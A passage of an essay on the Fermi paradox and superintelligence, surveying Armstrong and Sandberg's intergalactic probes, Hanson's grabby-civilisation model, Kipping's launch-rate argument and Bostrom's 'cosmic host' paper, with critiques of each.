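Armstrong and Sandberg say their weakest assumptions are about the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe. They calculated that about 31 probes would have to set out for the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and allowed for 40. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of the dust, so with ten times as much dust it would be 31 to the tenth power, or about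 800 trillion. They concede that leaving our local group of galaxies would then be difficult.

If people could reach other galaxies, so could other civilisations. Those that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. Any explanation of why nobody has come here therefore has to cover those galaxies as well as our own. Expansion wouldn't require everyone to want it. A minority might leave to escape its rulers, and the rulers might send probes ahead to stop it. Even a civilisation with no use for other galaxies might occupy them to keep a rival out.

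Armstrong and Sandberg's paper helps Good explain how a single decision could keep every civilisation silent. They point out that one early civilisation could have put probes everywhere, with orders to prevent anyone else from building their own and to leave young species alone. Because the probes go straight to their targets, only one or two generations of copying separate any probe from the original orders, which leaves little opportunity for the orders to change. The probes could also carry Good's fixed constitution.

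### When expanding civilisations would meet

If there are no such probes, our own machines would have to travel until they met another civilisation. Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky over the speed of an intelligence explosion, later helped to estimate how long this would take. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues modelled "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent others like us from arising there.

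Hanson and colleagues tried to explain why humans seem to have appeared very early. Suppose that life has to pass through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing *n* of them in a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. If there are six, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly 2,000 times as long, so nearly all civilisations should appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues propose that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, after which nobody can evolve on an untouched planet, so civilisations like ours can only appear early.

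The model has three inputs.

| Input | How they estimated it |
|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a civilisation rises with time | From major events in the Earth's history, which suggest a power of about 6, or plausibly 3 to 12 |
| How often grabby civilisations begin | By treating our own date as a typical starting date |
| How fast they expand | From the absence of visibly altered regions in our sky |

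The last estimate depends on a selection effect. If a civilisation starts a billion light-years away and expands at half the speed of light, then, ignoring the expansion of space, its light arrives here after a billion years and its settlers after two billion. Anyone living here could see it coming for a billion years. If it expands at 90% of the speed of light, they could see it coming for only about 110 million years. The fact that we see no such civilisation therefore suggests that either none is on its way or any that is must be expanding very fast.

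With these inputs, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. An intelligence explosion would hardly change that date, because if it let us set out 1,000 years sooner, it would bring contact forward by at most 1,000 years. It might have a much greater effect on whether we ever set out.

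The model also implies that quiet civilisations can be common only if very few of them ever become grabby, because grabby civilisations are rare. For us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations must become grabby. For us to expect that one is active now, the proportion must be below about one in ten million. But Hanson and colleagues assume that the zoo hypothesis is false, so these results are not evidence against Good's watchers.

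Much of the model depends on the hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the assumptions behind them and offers an alternative in which something like humans was a more predictable result of evolution. The paper does not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. But if its alternative is right, we may not be unusually early, and there would be less need for grabby civilisations as an explanation.

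Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, thinks that this dependence has blunted the model's impact, and tries to do without it. He assumes only that each galaxy has a constant chance per year of launching a wave of self-replicating machines, that the waves travel at a fixed speed, and that none began before a certain date. The fraction of galaxies they have filled is then 1 − e^(−*X*), where *X* is the average number of waves that would have reached a galaxy by now. In a universe that did not expand, *X* would grow roughly as the fourth power of time, because the volume each wave fills grows as the cube of time and new waves keep starting. Doubling the time would then raise *X* sixteenfold, and a rise from 0.1 to 1.6, for example, would take the filled fraction from about 10% to about 80%. Real waves would fill space more slowly because the galaxies are moving apart.

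Even so, launches from a tiny fraction of galaxies would be enough to fill much of the universe. If waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light and the first launch was possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half of the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one per billion would be enough. So either such launches are extremely rare or much of the universe is already occupied.

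It is hard to infer from our own existence how much of the universe is filled, because nobody like us could evolve in a filled region, so we would find ourselves in an empty one however few were left. Kipping considers a rule, popular with some philosophers, that favours theories on which more observers exist. If the number of civilisations rises in proportion to the launch rate λ, the number that still see an empty sky is proportional to λe^(−*k*λ), where *k* is a constant. This is largest when *k*λ = 1, which makes the filled fraction 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Other philosophers reject the rule, and Kipping accepts that the dispute is unresolved. His result is close to Hanson and colleagues' 40–50%, but the agreement means little, because both figures depend on assumptions about how typical we are and nobody has seen a filled region.

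### Rules that nobody announces

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers civilisations that may be too far away ever to meet us. He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. They might be old civilisations, superintelligent machines, gods, or the operators of a computer simulation in which we live. He thinks at least one of these probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and would then contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. The host may have norms, and he argues that we have moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that respects them.

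The selfish reason can apply even if no signal passes between us. Suppose our machine and a distant civilisation can each spend 10 units of resources on something worth 30 units to the other. If both do it, each gains a net 20 units. Neither can see what the other does, so each seems to do best by keeping its 10 units and hoping the other helps. But suppose the civilisation can work out how machines like ours would behave, and helps only those that would have helped it. A machine that understood this would have a reason to help. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be much better than we are at working out what such norms require, so the host may want us to build one.

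He draws tentative conclusions about timing. The host would probably not mind if the leading developer paused for six months to check its safety measures, because competitors would soon catch up. It might object to a six-month worldwide ban, because the political forces behind the ban could grow stronger and make it permanent. He adds that the host might prefer us to learn how to control the machine's goals before we build it, if the delay did not much raise the risk of never building it.

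The selfish argument works only for a machine that cares about things it will never see. If ours wanted only to improve life on Earth, a civilisation beyond its reach could do nothing to reward it. The machine would also have to guess what the host wanted, and an infinite universe presumably contains civilisations that want opposite things. Bostrom recognises that their preferences would need weighting and lists possibilities such as one vote per civilisation or one per unit of energy, but he has no way to tell which they use. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens expand, and whether very different minds come to think alike. These objections do less to weaken the moral argument, which resembles the case for following the house rules when we visit someone.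 Unlike a guest, though, the machine could not ask what the rules are.

*God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024) welcomes Bostrom's paper from a religious perspective, arguing that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. That conclusion doesn't follow, because some civilisation has to be the first in its region, and someone who thinks life hardly ever begins can consistently expect it to be ours.

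Bostrom's host and Good's galactic government both consist of older and more powerful minds, probably with some shared rules, and in both theories an ultraintelligent machine changes our standing with them. Good expected the machine to make us troublesome, so that the authorities would have to step in. Bostrom hopes it will make us better citizens, because it could discover the rules and follow them without the authorities having to intervene.

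Good dealt with distance by relying on local officials with copies of a constitution, whereas Bostrom's civilisations need no messages, because each works out for itself what the others would agree to. But a distant civilisation couldn't learn from such reasoning that we had just built the machine, so it would have no reason to contact us soon afterwards.

If somebody builds the machine and no contact follows, that would therefore be evidence against Good's watchers but not against Bostrom's host. The only visible sign of the host might be a machine that left alone resources it could easily have taken, but its makers' training would explain that more simply.
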